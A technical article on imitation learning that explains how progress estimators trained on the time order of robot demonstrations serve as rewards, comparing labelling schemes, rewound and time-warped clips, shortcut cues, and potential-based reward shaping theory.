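# Task progress learned from demonstrations as a substitute for a stated goal in imitation learning

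## Imitation learning when no one has written down the goal

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of people or programs that already have it. Each recorded performance is called a demonstration, and the program being trained is called the learner. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) trace the field from early attempts to mimic human behaviour to a general method for learning from any proficient agent. Engineers use demonstrations mostly when showing a task is easier than writing code that defines what counts as doing it well. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, gives car driving and conversation as examples.

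One family of methods relies on the order of events in a demonstration. In a recording of a successful attempt, later moments are usually closer to the finish than earlier ones. A progress estimator is a model trained on that order to estimate how far along the task a new situation is. The learner can then earn reward for raising the estimate, even though nobody has written a reward for the task itself.

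### A robot arm, a ball and a basket

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built *Meta-World*, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one, the arm must pick up a ball and put it in a basket, and the ball and basket start in new positions each time.

A state describes the situation at one moment. In Meta-World it is a list of 39 numbers: where the gripper is and how far it is open, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same measurements from the moment before, and the position of the goal. An action is what the arm does next, here four numbers between −1 and 1, three to shift the gripper and one to set the force of its fingers. A policy is a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action or into probabilities over actions. After each step the learner receives a number, the reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial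 and error so that the rewards of a whole attempt add up to as much as possible. The sum usually gives less weight to later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. They let an attempt run for 500 steps.

### Why the reward is hard to write

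Someone has to supply the reward, and *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019) lists three requirements for it: it must convey the task, be efficient to optimise and be easy to compute. If the task is to put a ball in a basket, the obvious reward is 1 when the ball is in the basket and 0 otherwise. This conveys the task well but gives an untrained policy almost no guidance. A policy with random weights has to reach the ball, close the fingers on it, lift it, carry it and then let go before it receives any reward. Until then every attempt scores 0, so there is no reason to prefer one to another. *AlphaCNOT* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to quantum circuits, notes that an untrained model would likewise fail every early attempt and so receive a constant reward.

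A reward given only at the end provides little information even after the first success. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that it does not distinguish actions that advanced the task from those that changed nothing or undid earlier work. *BEE* (2026) does train physical robots with a success-only reward, on charging a phone, hanging up a snack and placing a bowl, but it starts from a vision-language-action model (a network already trained to turn images and instructions into movements) rather than from random weights.

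The usual remedy is a dense reward, one that varies from step to step and rises as the arm gets nearer to success. Designing one takes work. For Meta-World's basketball reward, someone had to choose each of the following numbers for that one task. One term measures how well the fingers surround the ball, with three separate tolerances (0.025, 0.06 and 0.005 in the simulator's units of length). A bonus applies only if the gripper is within 0.035 of the ball, the finger reading is above zero and the ball has risen by more than 0.01. Another term grows as the ball nears the basket, with vertical distance counting double, and the ball counts as delivered once that weighted distance falls below 0.08.

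McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) report in *Meta-World+* that Meta-World's designers first wrote one reward function, for moving an object past a wall, and cut steps out of it to suit the other tasks. On some of those tasks, optimising the reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. The designers then wrote 50 mostly separate functions, and could add constraints to any of them until a standard algorithm learned the task well enough. One multi-task method reached a 26 per cent success rate on a set of ten tasks under the old rewards and 74 per cent under the new ones.

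All this assumes that the program can read the ball's exact position, which is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. For this reason, *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) sets aside Meta-World's dense rewards and tests with success-only ones. *BEE* does use a dense reward on a physical robot, for aligning a cloth with a target region. That reward needs a vision module to outline the cloth and the region, and a person had to set the threshold for success, an overlap of more than 0.85 (shared area divided by combined area).

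### Three ways to learn from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning needs no reward. It treats the demonstrations as a table of states and the actions the demonstrator took in them, and trains the policy to give those actions high probability by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. The learner needs no practice, but problems arise when it runs. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a slightly misaligned grasp can produce a view that no demonstration contains. The next action is then little better than a guess, and it tends to carry the arm further from the demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this covariate shift, where the states the learner meets differ from those it trained on and small errors compound.

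How quickly errors compound depends on whether actions are discrete or continuous. When they are discrete, like chess moves, the error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially in continuous control, even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and disturbances to the physical system die out by themselves. On some problems of this type, any smooth, deterministic learner makes an error when it acts that is at least exp(Ω(H)) times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's own states, where H is the number of steps.

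Simchowitz and colleagues find that the damage their theorem describes shrinks when a policy commits to several actions at a time, when it is a diffusion policy (one that produces actions by gradually removing noise), or when the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states. The theorem also covers only learners that never practise in the environment or consult the demonstrator again. In DAgger, the standard fix, the learner acts, an expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reached, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset (*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, 2026). This requires an expert to be available during training, but errors then grow linearly with time instead of quadratically, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026).

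Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as addressing why the demonstrator acts, whereas cloning addresses how. An inferred reward may still apply in altered surroundings where copied movements would fail. But Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, call the problem ill-defined because many rewards fit the same policy. A set of basketball demonstrations fits a reward for getting the ball into the basket, but also a reward for opening the fingers above the rim, and even a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. If the basket had a lid, opening the fingers above the rim would still earn the second reward, but the ball would not go in. The maximum-entropy method chooses the most random policy that still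 explains the demonstrations, which determines the policy but leaves the choice among rewards open.

In adversarial imitation the reward comes from a classifier that trains alongside the learner. The classifier c(s,a) learns to output a number near 1 for the demonstrator's state–action pairs and near 0 for the learner's, and the learner receives

$$r(s,a) = \log c(s,a) - \log\bigl(1 - c(s,a)\bigr).$$

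If the classifier is as good as it can be, the reward equals the logarithm of the ratio between how often the demonstrator visits the pair and how often the learner does. The reward is positive for pairs the learner visits less often than the demonstrator, so it draws a learner that has drifted off back towards the demonstrations, which cloning does not do.

The classifier's weakness is that it can use any difference between the demonstrations and the learner's behaviour to tell them apart. Suppose the basket stood on the left of the table in every demonstration, while the learner practises with baskets everywhere. The classifier can score well by checking where the basket is, and the learner then gets a low reward even when it plays well with a basket on the right. *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (Lee, Szot and colleagues, 2021) attributes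 the poor results of adversarial methods to such spurious associations when starting positions or goals differ slightly from the demonstrated ones.

Cloning and the original adversarial method also need the demonstrator's actions. A robot can record these as joint torques while a person guides its arm by hand, but Burnwal and colleagues note that such demonstrations can be difficult or even impossible to collect, for instance where few people are available to give them in person. A video of a person playing basketball contains no motor commands. Learning from states or images alone is called imitation from observation. An adversarial learner can do this with a classifier that compares only states. Another option is to use the order in which the states occur.

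### Time order as a free label

Any recording shows which of two moments came later, and nobody has to annotate it. "Temporal order is a free supervisory signal," as *STEAM* (2026) puts it. Lee and colleagues train a progress estimator f to predict goal proximity, a number that equals 1 at the end of a demonstration and shrinks by a constant factor for each step before it. The learner then practises, and at each step its reward is the increase in the estimate:

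$$r_t = f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t).$$

If the estimate is 0.20 with the gripper beside the ball and 0.35 with the ball in its grip, grasping the ball gives a reward of 0.15 and dropping it again gives −0.15. A progress reward is any reward computed from a progress estimator's value or from the change in that value. Unlike the success-only reward, it gives feedback long before the first ball goes in. It doesn't use hand-set distances for grasping and lifting or the demonstrator's actions.

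*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same label differently. It trains a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, to put shuffled frames of expert videos back in order. It then rewards the learner when the model's ranking of the learner's recent frames agrees with their actual order.

Lee and colleagues expect a progress estimator to generalise better than a classifier. They argue that a single feature can be enough to separate demonstrator from learner, whereas placing a state on a continuous scale takes features that follow the task. This is plausible but not certain, since anything that changes steadily through a recording, such as a lengthening shadow, also predicts time. Similarly, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that any score that rises with time will pass a test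 of whether later frames score higher, even if it doesn't track the task.

### Three meanings of "no stated goal"

All this work lacks a reward function or a test for success. Somebody may still have specified the goal, and the literature mixes three situations.

The goal may be implicit in how the demonstrations end. If every recording ends with the ball in the same basket, the progress estimator treats whatever the final moments have in common as the finished state. It needs only the current state as input, but changing the goal to a different basket requires recording new demonstrations.

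The goal may instead be given as an image or as part of the state. *ProgAgent* (2026) trains an estimator that compares the initial observation, the current one and one of the goal. Lee and colleagues assume only that the state contains the goal "explicitly or implicitly", but in their block-moving tasks it explicitly includes the goal position. The learner is therefore told where the block should go, and an estimator can use the distance between the block and that position. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone has to prepare goal images, and that a change of camera angle or layout can disrupt the comparison.

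The goal may also be a sentence, such as "put the ball in the basket". According to Zhang and colleagues, most progress reward models now work this way. One estimator can then serve many tasks, but a sentence leaves physical details open, such as whether the basket may tip over. Here someone has written down the goal in words, and the estimator translates it into numbers. Zhang and colleagues also describe goals written as code, with conditions on the positions of objects, but this is close to writing the reward by hand.

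If a robot's state includes the target's coordinates, its success does not show that it could infer the target from how the recorded demonstrations end.

### What a progress estimator takes for granted

Training on time order uses time as a proxy for progress, which works only if the demonstrations and the task meet several conditions.

1. The demonstrations succeed. The last moment of a botched attempt would otherwise get the same top label as the last moment of a good one. Lee and colleagues assume success outright.

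2. The recording ends at the goal. If the operator lets it run on while the arm returns to rest, the highest label goes to a resting arm with an empty gripper, which is also roughly how the task began.

3. The demonstrator advances steadily. People hesitate, overshoot and make needless adjustments, so a later moment can be physically farther from success than an earlier one, as *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) observes of precise manipulation. *UR-VC* (2026) adds that time labels rise by construction even while real progress stalls or reverses, and that differences in timing between recordings distort the labels further.

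4. The current observation reveals how far along the task is. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) describes a test on a mirrored sequence, in which the same scene carried more than one time label. The resulting predictions had no correlation with the labels. Ordinary tasks can have a milder form of the problem: if the arm has to deliver several balls, picking up the second looks almost the same as picking up the first. An estimator with a memory of earlier steps may cope, but one that receives a single image cannot.

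5. The estimate stays sensible away from the demonstrations. Successful recordings contain few dropped balls, whereas a beginner drops them constantly and spends much of its time in unfamiliar states, where its reward is whatever the estimator happens to output. Lee and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit over-optimistic predictions there. Covariate shift, which in cloning spoils the actions, can spoil the reward here. An estimator trained only on balls that rise towards the rim and drop in might give a high score to a ball pressed against the outside of the basket at the same height.

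## How demonstrations become progress labels

A progress estimator learns from examples that each pair one or two frames with a target number, called a label. Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the estimator's output is from the label. According to Zhang and colleagues, time order is the most common source of labels that need no human annotator. Several methods turn time into a number, and their labels differ when demonstrators work at different speeds or make mistakes.

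Three invented recordings of the ball-and-basket task illustrate this. In recording A, the gripper is beside the ball at step 3, the arm holds the ball in the air at step 5, and the ball is in the basket at step 10, the final step. Recording B shows the same movements at half speed, so the same situations occur at steps 6, 10 and 20. Recording C starts like A, but the arm then holds the ball still for two steps and drops it. At step 8 the ball is on the table beside the gripper, exactly as it was at step 3. The arm picks it up again, holds it in the air at step 10 and finishes at step 15.

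### Labels for a single frame

The simplest label is the elapsed fraction, t/T, where t is the current step and T the last one. Goal proximity depends instead on the number of steps still to come: it is δ^(T−t), with δ a constant slightly below 1. Either label can serve as y in a squared-error loss,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(s_t) - y_t)^2\right], \qquad y_t = \frac{t}{T} \quad\text{or}\quad y_t = \delta^{\,T-t}.$$

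Lee and colleagues' goal-proximity method has a second term that pushes the estimate towards zero on states from the learner's own practice. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) objects that this also lowers the estimate for new states on a shorter route to the goal.

With δ = 0.9, the three recordings receive these labels:

| Recording | Step | Situation | Elapsed fraction | Goal proximity |
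|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 10 | Gripper beside ball | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| A | 5 of 10 | Ball held in the air | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| B | 6 of 20 | Gripper beside ball | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| B | 10 of 20 | Ball held in the air | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| C | 3 of 15 | Gripper beside ball | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| C | 5 of 15 | Ball held, pause begins | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| C | 7 of 15 | Ball held, pause ends | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| C | 8 of 15 | Ball dropped, gripper beside it | 0.53 | 0.48 |
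| C | 10 of 15 | Ball held again | 0.67 | 0.59 |

A demonstration at half speed gives the held ball the same elapsed fraction but lowers its goal proximity from 0.59 to 0.35. Both labels rise during the pause, even though nothing moves, and also when the ball falls.

A mistake also affects the labels of earlier frames. At step 5, recordings A and C show the same thing, but C's labels are lower because of a later drop. After the drop, when the gripper is beside the ball with seven steps to go, goal proximity is 0.48 in both recordings, but the elapsed fraction in C is still wrong, at 0.53 instead of 0.30. So the elapsed fraction works better when demonstrators are uniformly slow, and goal proximity works better when they make a mistake early and then recover.

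In long tasks, a δ closer to 1 makes the labels of frames far from the end easier to tell apart. At δ = 0.9, a frame 50 steps from the end has a label of about 0.005, which is hard to tell from the label of a frame 60 steps from the end.

Even in a faultless demonstration, a task seldom advances at a steady rate. Zhang and colleagues note that reaching a subgoal can move a task forward suddenly, whereas searching or careful alignment can take a long time with little visible gain. Labels based on elapsed time can also hide setbacks. *UR-VC* adjusted such labels to match what the camera showed in a cloth-handling task, and 13.4 per cent of frames then showed a loss of progress over the next 1.7 seconds or so. In one episode, a grasp slipped and wrinkles returned to the cloth. The adjusted estimate still had a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time, so a high correlation does not rule out many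 local setbacks.

### Labels for a pair of frames

An estimator can also take two frames and predict the signed temporal distance between them, j − i for a frame at step i followed by one at step j. The label is negative when the second frame is the earlier one. Training again minimises squared error, or the network chooses among bins of distance, as in *TimeRewarder* (2025). A logarithmic version,

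$$y_{ij} = \operatorname{sign}(j-i)\,\log\bigl(1 + |j-i|\bigr),$$

keeps small distances apart and compresses large ones.

These labels don't use T, so they can be computed from any stretch of a recording, and a later mistake cannot change the label of an earlier pair. They do depend on the demonstration's speed. Going from the gripper beside the ball to the ball in the air is labeled +2 in A and in C before the drop, but +4 in B. The whole task is labeled +10 in A and +20 in B, and the log form narrows that gap to 2.40 and 3.04. In C, the label from the held ball at step 5 to the fallen ball at step 8 is +3, although the situation has gone back by two of A's steps. Reversing the pair gives −3, so the training data does include negative labels, but this one teaches the network to give a negative label to a ball going from the table into the gripper, which is progress.

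### Ranking without distances

Ranking keeps the order of the frames and discards the amount of time between them. The network assigns each frame a score u(s). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities of winning a comparison, then gives the probability that frame i comes after frame j:

$$P(i \text{ after } j) = \frac{e^{u(s_i)}}{e^{u(s_i)} + e^{u(s_j)}}.$$

Training minimises −log P for every pair in which i is actually later. Any two situations occur in the same order in recordings A and B, so speed has no effect. Dropping the ball still counts as an advance, because the ball falls after it is held.

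Pauses also matter because they add comparisons. The three recordings contain ten pairs in which one frame shows the ball on the table beside the gripper and the other shows it held in the air. The held-ball frame comes later in seven pairs and earlier in three. If the model were fitted to only those pairs, it would rank the held-ball frame ahead with a probability of 0.7. Without the two extra frames of holding still, the held-ball frame would come later in five pairs and earlier in one.

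*Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) turned this loss into a reward for learning from video. It assumes the demonstrations are optimal and always move towards the goal. If the starting frame has a score of 0, the probability that a state s with score u(s) is further along than the start is p(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−u(s))), and log p(s) can serve as the reward.

On its own this reward misleads a learner that leaves the demonstrated path. Yang and colleagues plotted the scores for a maze with two walls and 20 demonstrations, and found high values in regions that no demonstrator had entered. Moving greedily towards higher scores did not necessarily lead to the exit. They therefore added the adversarial reward, with a classifier D that compares only states:

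$$r(s) = \log p(s) + \alpha\bigl[\log D(s) - \log(1 - D(s))\bigr].$$

The constant α sets the weight of the classifier, and the ranking supplies a direction of progress that the classifier lacks. With the combined reward, a real robot arm learned to open a drawer, draw, and push an object around an obstacle. It learned none of these tasks from the adversarial reward alone. In a sweeping task, it left no objects on the table with the combined reward and 60 per cent of them with the adversarial reward. The advantage was less consistent in simulation, where a method that matches whole trajectories did better at opening a door and at pushing. Yang and colleagues also report that the classifier is sensitive to changes in the background, a weakness that ranking alone does not have.

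### Distance to the final state

A network can also learn to place observations in a space where the distance to the finished state shrinks as the task advances. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Dense Rewards for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks*, did this for putting a peg in a hole and a USB plug in a socket. An encoder h turns camera images and force readings into a vector, and progress is the share of the initial distance that the robot has covered:

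$$R(s_t) = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{dist}(h(s_t), h(s_G))}{\operatorname{dist}(h(s_0), h(s_G))}.$$

Here s_G is the goal state, and dist is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The encoder learns from a triplet loss, which compares two states with the goal. For states more than four steps apart, the loss is zero only if the later one is nearer the goal by at least 0.04 for each step between them. States up to four steps apart should be almost equally near the goal, with the later one nearer by no more than 0.04. In recording C, steps 3 and 8 show the same scene five steps apart, so step 8 should be at least 0.2 nearer the goal. If the sensor readings are also the same, no encoder can meet this requirement, and the loss for this pair stays above zero.

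Wu and colleagues needed only one demonstration. They started a simulated robot at the goal, tried 500 random actions, kept the result closest to the demonstration's preceding state, and repeated this until the arm was back in the start region. They used the number of steps back from the goal as the time labels. A standard algorithm learned both tasks faster with the resulting reward than with a hand-written distance reward. A success-only reward produced no successes in the same training time. The method requires a known goal state and a task without detours, and it was tested only in simulation.

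Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, learned such a distance from first-person videos of people, with no robot data. Their method, VIP, takes the last frame of a clip as the goal and charges a penalty of 1 for every step before it. With n steps to go, the discounted penalties add up to

$$d_n = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

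Since γ^n is goal proximity under another name, this target is goal proximity on a different scale. Slow work and dropped balls distort it in the same way. Writing d(o) for the distance between the encodings of frame o and the goal image, o₀ for the first frame of the clip, and o and o′ for two successive frames before the goal, the loss is

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[d(o_0)\right] + \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\bigl(1 + \gamma\, d(o') - d(o)\bigr)\right].$$

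The first term pulls the start of the clip towards the goal. The second grows quickly if a frame is not about one step farther away than its successor. (The paper prints the two distances in the exponent with the opposite signs, which do not follow from its own derivation and would push later frames away from the goal.)

The reward is the decrease in distance from one frame to the next. Ma and colleagues tested it on four tasks with a real arm, using about 20 demonstrations each. They trained the arm by cloning the demonstrations, with more weight on actions that brought a higher reward. Over ten trials per task, the success rates were 100, 90, 60 and 90 per cent, compared with 50, 50, 10 and 20 per cent for unweighted cloning with the same encoder. The arm never succeeded with an encoder trained only on the task's 20 or so demonstrations, so the large video collection was essential.

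### How estimates can differ from their labels

None of the labels described so far decreases when the ball falls, but an estimator trained on them may still correctly lower its estimate. A network that receives only the current frame has to give identical frames the same output, and under squared error the best output is the average of their labels. Averaged over the three recordings, the elapsed fraction is 0.33 when the ball is on the table beside the gripper and 0.48 when it is in the air. The estimate would therefore decrease by about 0.14 as the ball falls, even though the label in recording C rises.

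Wu and colleagues tested their peg-in-hole reward on scripted movements that had not been used to train it. The reward levelled off while the robot was aligning the peg, and fell below 0.1 when the peg slid off and lost contact with the surface. The force reading changed abruptly at the same moment, which may be why the reward fell so far even though the peg was still close to the hole.

An estimator with a memory, which also receives the earlier frames, has less of this protection. It can tell the second time the gripper is beside the ball from the first, so it can reproduce the rising labels of recording C exactly. A task with several balls requires a memory, so several groups have kept it and added training examples in which the label falls.

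### Rewound video

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train an estimator with squared error to predict the elapsed fraction from all the frames so far and a written instruction. To create setbacks, they cut some successful recordings at a random frame i and append the preceding k frames in reverse order. The t-th appended frame gets the label (i − t)/T, so the labels fall during the reversed part. Recording A cut at step 5 and rewound by two frames has final labels of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and looks like an arm that raises a ball and puts it back. They also train the estimator to output zero when the video and the instruction don't match.

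To test the estimator, the group collected failures, near-successes and successes from policies at different stages of training, on 17 simulated tasks it had not seen. The rank correlation between its average reward and the correct order was 0.82, and 0.56 when they left out the rewinding. On a two-armed robot, about an hour of practice with this reward raised average success over five tasks from 12 to 68 per cent. The progress estimate was not the only reward during that practice, because a person also signalled success, which added a bonus and ended the attempt.

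Real setbacks look different from rewound demonstrations. A rewound grasp shows the gripper lowering the ball gently and opening around it, whereas a ball that slips falls faster, bounces and may roll off the table while the gripper stays in the air. Rewound clips also contain only situations from successful attempts, so they never show a ball on the floor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound clips are physically implausible, but argue that this should do no harm because a learner will never produce them. This addresses the concern about implausible clips but leaves real failures missing from training. In the survey, Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, warning that implausible synthetic failures can leave artefacts for a learner to exploit.

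### Time-warped and reversed clips

*WARP-RM* (Yu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) varies a clip's speed as well as its direction, whereas rewinding alone keeps the demonstrator's pace. It draws 32 frames from a recording at a playback speed that drifts smoothly between slow motion and fast-forward, and reverses the direction at random points. Each frame's label is its signed distance in time from the first frame of the clip, divided by a fixed length. For example, if a clip contains frames 2, 3, 5, 8, 7 and 5 of recording A, the distances before division are 0, +1, +3, +6, +5 and +3. The network predicts a probability distribution over 30 bins and trains with a cross-entropy loss, which penalises it for giving the correct bins low probability.

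The difference between successive predictions gives the speed of progress, which is about 1 at the average pace of the reference demonstrations, near 0 during a pause and negative during a setback. Yu, Goldberg and colleagues used this speed to choose training data for cloning rather than as a reward for practice. They discarded short runs of actions that ended below the reference pace and gave faster runs more weight.

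The main task was to fold a T-shirt that started in a crumpled heap. The demonstrations lasted up to 90 seconds, and many included fumbles. Ordinary cloning succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, and the weighted version succeeded in 19. In a simulated task of putting six bottles in a bin, training on the selected data led to 4.53 bottles per scene, compared with 3.77 for a random selection of the same size. Selecting data by ReWiND's estimates led to 3.78, so rewinding alone was no better than chance at picking useful data for this task.

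A direct check compared the predicted speed during mistakes, which independent annotators had marked in folding videos, with the predicted speed during equally long productive stretches of the same videos. It was lower during the mistake in 23 of 24 cases. Predicted speed scored 0.83 at separating mistake frames from productive ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the speed of the arms alone scored 0.61.

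All the negative examples still come from reversed playback. Yu, Goldberg and colleagues concede that real setbacks happen forward in time and advise others to check whether the method works on their own tasks. Warping also doesn't correct mistakes inside a training recording. The drop in recording C gets a positive label, and the reversed clip, in which the ball rises from the table into the gripper, gets a negative one. The group limited this problem by training the estimator only on the 1,950 shortest demonstrations, none longer than a minute.

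### Marked retries

Real mistakes are already present in many demonstrations, and a person can point them out. In *HELP* (2026), annotators mark meaningful moments with signed progress values that may go down as well as up. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, ask for less: only the moment at which the operator starts to correct a mistake. Their method, ReTVL, assumes that progress is lowest around this mark. Frames shortly before and after it should score higher than frames close to it, which gives pairs for a ranking loss,

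$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[w \,\log \sigma\left(\frac{V(h^+) - V(h^-)}{\tau}\right)\right].$$

V is the estimate, h⁺ is the short run of frames that should score higher, h⁻ is the run that should score lower, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss changes. The weight w shrinks as h⁺ gets farther from the mark. Outside these neighbourhoods, successful recordings keep the elapsed fraction as their label. With a mark at step 8 of recording C, the held ball at step 5 now correctly ranks above the fallen ball.

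On four tasks with a real arm, Qin and colleagues measured how well estimators scored the moments before a mistake above the moment of retry. ReTVL reached 0.740 out of 1, while three progress estimators trained without the marks scored between 0.086 and 0.329. The estimator with the lowest score had the best value-order correlation (the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful recordings), at 0.994. Part of ReTVL's lead is expected because it was trained on the same kind of mark that the test uses. This objection applies less to the cloning results. Over 20 trials per task, average success was 41 per cent with all actions weighted equally, 63 per cent with weights from the best of the other estimators, and 80 per cent with weights from ReTVL.

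The form of the label mattered as well as the marking of retries. When Qin and colleagues lowered the elapsed fraction around each retry and trained on the resulting numbers, the score fell from 0.740 to 0.486. A comparison requires only that one moment be worse than another, whereas the elapsed fraction also has to be lowered by the right amount.

ReTVL learns about mistakes that an operator noticed and corrected. Qin and colleagues say that its assumption that progress dips and then recovers may not fit exploratory retries or failed corrections. They also haven't used its progress estimate as a reward for a robot that practises and makes its own errors.

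### Clocks and other shortcuts

All these methods can go wrong if the input reveals how much time has passed, because a network can then reduce its loss more easily by reading the time than by looking at the ball. The clue may be inside the picture, like a wall clock or the turn counter on the screen of the computer game NetHack, or it may come from how the network receives its input, such as the number of frames so far.

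ReWiND estimates progress with a transformer, a type of model that normally receives a code for each frame's position in the sequence. Zhang, Luo and colleagues gave it a code for the first frame only, so that it could not estimate progress by counting frames. When they restored the codes for all frames, the rank correlation between estimate and time on successful videos of new tasks rose from 0.79 to 0.85. But the network's score for ranking failures, near-successes and successes in the right order fell from 0.82 to 0.71, so a test on successful videos alone would have favored the version that could count frames.

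Changing a clip's playback weakens the link between frame count and progress label. In a time-warped clip, the tenth frame may show far more progress than the first, the same amount or less. Liang and colleagues describe two related techniques. One repeats frames so that a network learns that time can pass without progress. The other shuffles frames before a vision-language model estimates how complete the task looks in each.

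None of this stops the estimator from relying on a clock that is visible in the picture. In a reversed clip the clock also runs backwards, so it still predicts the label perfectly. When a robot actually drops a ball, the clock keeps running forward and the estimate rises. Covering the clock solves the problem if someone has noticed it, but a slow change, such as a bin filling up, is harder to spot. The level of the bin may also be information the estimator needs.

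## What theory says about a progress estimate used as the only reward

The designer of a learning system must choose how to turn a progress estimator's output into a reward. Let f be the estimator, s the state before an action and s′ the state after it. The reward at each step can be the estimate itself, f(s′); the change in the estimate, f(s′) − f(s), as in Lee and colleagues' method; or γf(s′) − f(s), which differs from the change only by the discount factor γ. These formulas can favour quite different behaviour even when the estimator is accurate.

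### The shaping theorem

Engineers often use reward shaping, which adds a second reward to the task reward so that the learner gets feedback sooner. The added reward can change what the learner learns to do. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the learner rode in a loop and kept collecting the reward.

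In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of extra reward that cannot have this effect. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the task reward R with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Their theorem is that the best policies under R′ are exactly the best policies under R, whatever Φ is and however actions change the state. The proof, which Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) restate in *Calculus on MDPs*, adds up the extra rewards over an attempt of T steps:

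$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because the potential of each intermediate state is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, with the same discount. If the attempt never ends and Φ is bounded, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) goes to zero. If the attempt ends, the term can be removed by setting the potential of the final state to zero, as *Event2Reward* (2026) does in its robot experiments. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy because the learner does not choose where it starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

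According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus published an earlier form of the result in 1975. Ng, Harada and Russell added the partial converse that no other extra reward preserves the best policies in every possible environment. Jenner and colleagues proved that this still holds when some moves between states are known to be impossible, as long as different actions can lead to different next states.

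*AtomicRL* (2026) sets the shaping reward to zero on the last step, including when time runs out, instead of setting the final potential to zero. This leaves γ^(T−1)Φ(s_(T−1)) in the discounted sum of shaping rewards, so an attempt that times out near the goal earns more than one that times out far from it. *AtomicRL* also uses a success-only task reward and reduces the weight on shaping during training, which limits the distortion from this term.

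### Demonstrations as a hint beside a task reward

The theorem makes it fairly safe to build a potential from imperfect demonstrations when a task reward exists. In *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016) inferred a reward function from a person's demonstrations and used it as the potential. They argue that the demonstrations need not be optimal because the learner still receives the task reward and will eventually learn from it.

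In their maze task, the learner with a fixed potential scored −7,973 on its first attempt, worse than the −3,730 scored by a learner without shaping. Over the whole experiment, however, its scores added up to about −93,600, better than the other learner's −151,500. By the last attempt, the difference between the two was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.052). This is what one would expect if shaping mainly changed how quickly the learner approached a good policy.

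*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) needs only one demonstration, which records no actions and may contain mistakes. At each step, the learner's temporary goal is the next state in the demonstration, and the potential is minus the distance to that goal. This gives the learner a hint to follow the demonstration, in addition to the task reward. Wang and colleagues proved that the temporary goal does not change which actions are best in a state, so a poor demonstration does not change the best policy. In grid mazes with sides of 10 to 30 squares, D-Shape needed less practice than ordinary Q-learning when the demonstration was optimal, and it still converged to the optimal policy when the demonstration was suboptimal.

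*Beyond Pixels* (2026) extends the approach to physical manipulation. Its method learns one potential from a few demonstrations and adds a second that rises each time the robot reaches a milestone, because a single potential can have flat stretches and local peaks where exploration gets stuck. The paper includes a proof that any policy that is best under the combined reward is also best for the original task.

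### Without a task reward, exact shaping teaches nothing

Suppose there is no task reward (R = 0) and the progress estimate f is used as the potential. If the final potential is zero, every policy earns −f(s₀), whether the arm puts the ball in the basket, throws it on the floor or never moves. In any state s, every action has the same long-run value, −f(s), so the learner has no basis for choosing one over another.

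Wiewiora (2011) shows that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential as its initial estimate of how good each state is. The progress estimate is thus a first guess about future reward. Training corrects this guess if there is a task reward, but without one the second learner receives only zero rewards, and its guess is gradually replaced with zero. A learner might head for high-progress states early in training, but it would lose this preference as training continued.

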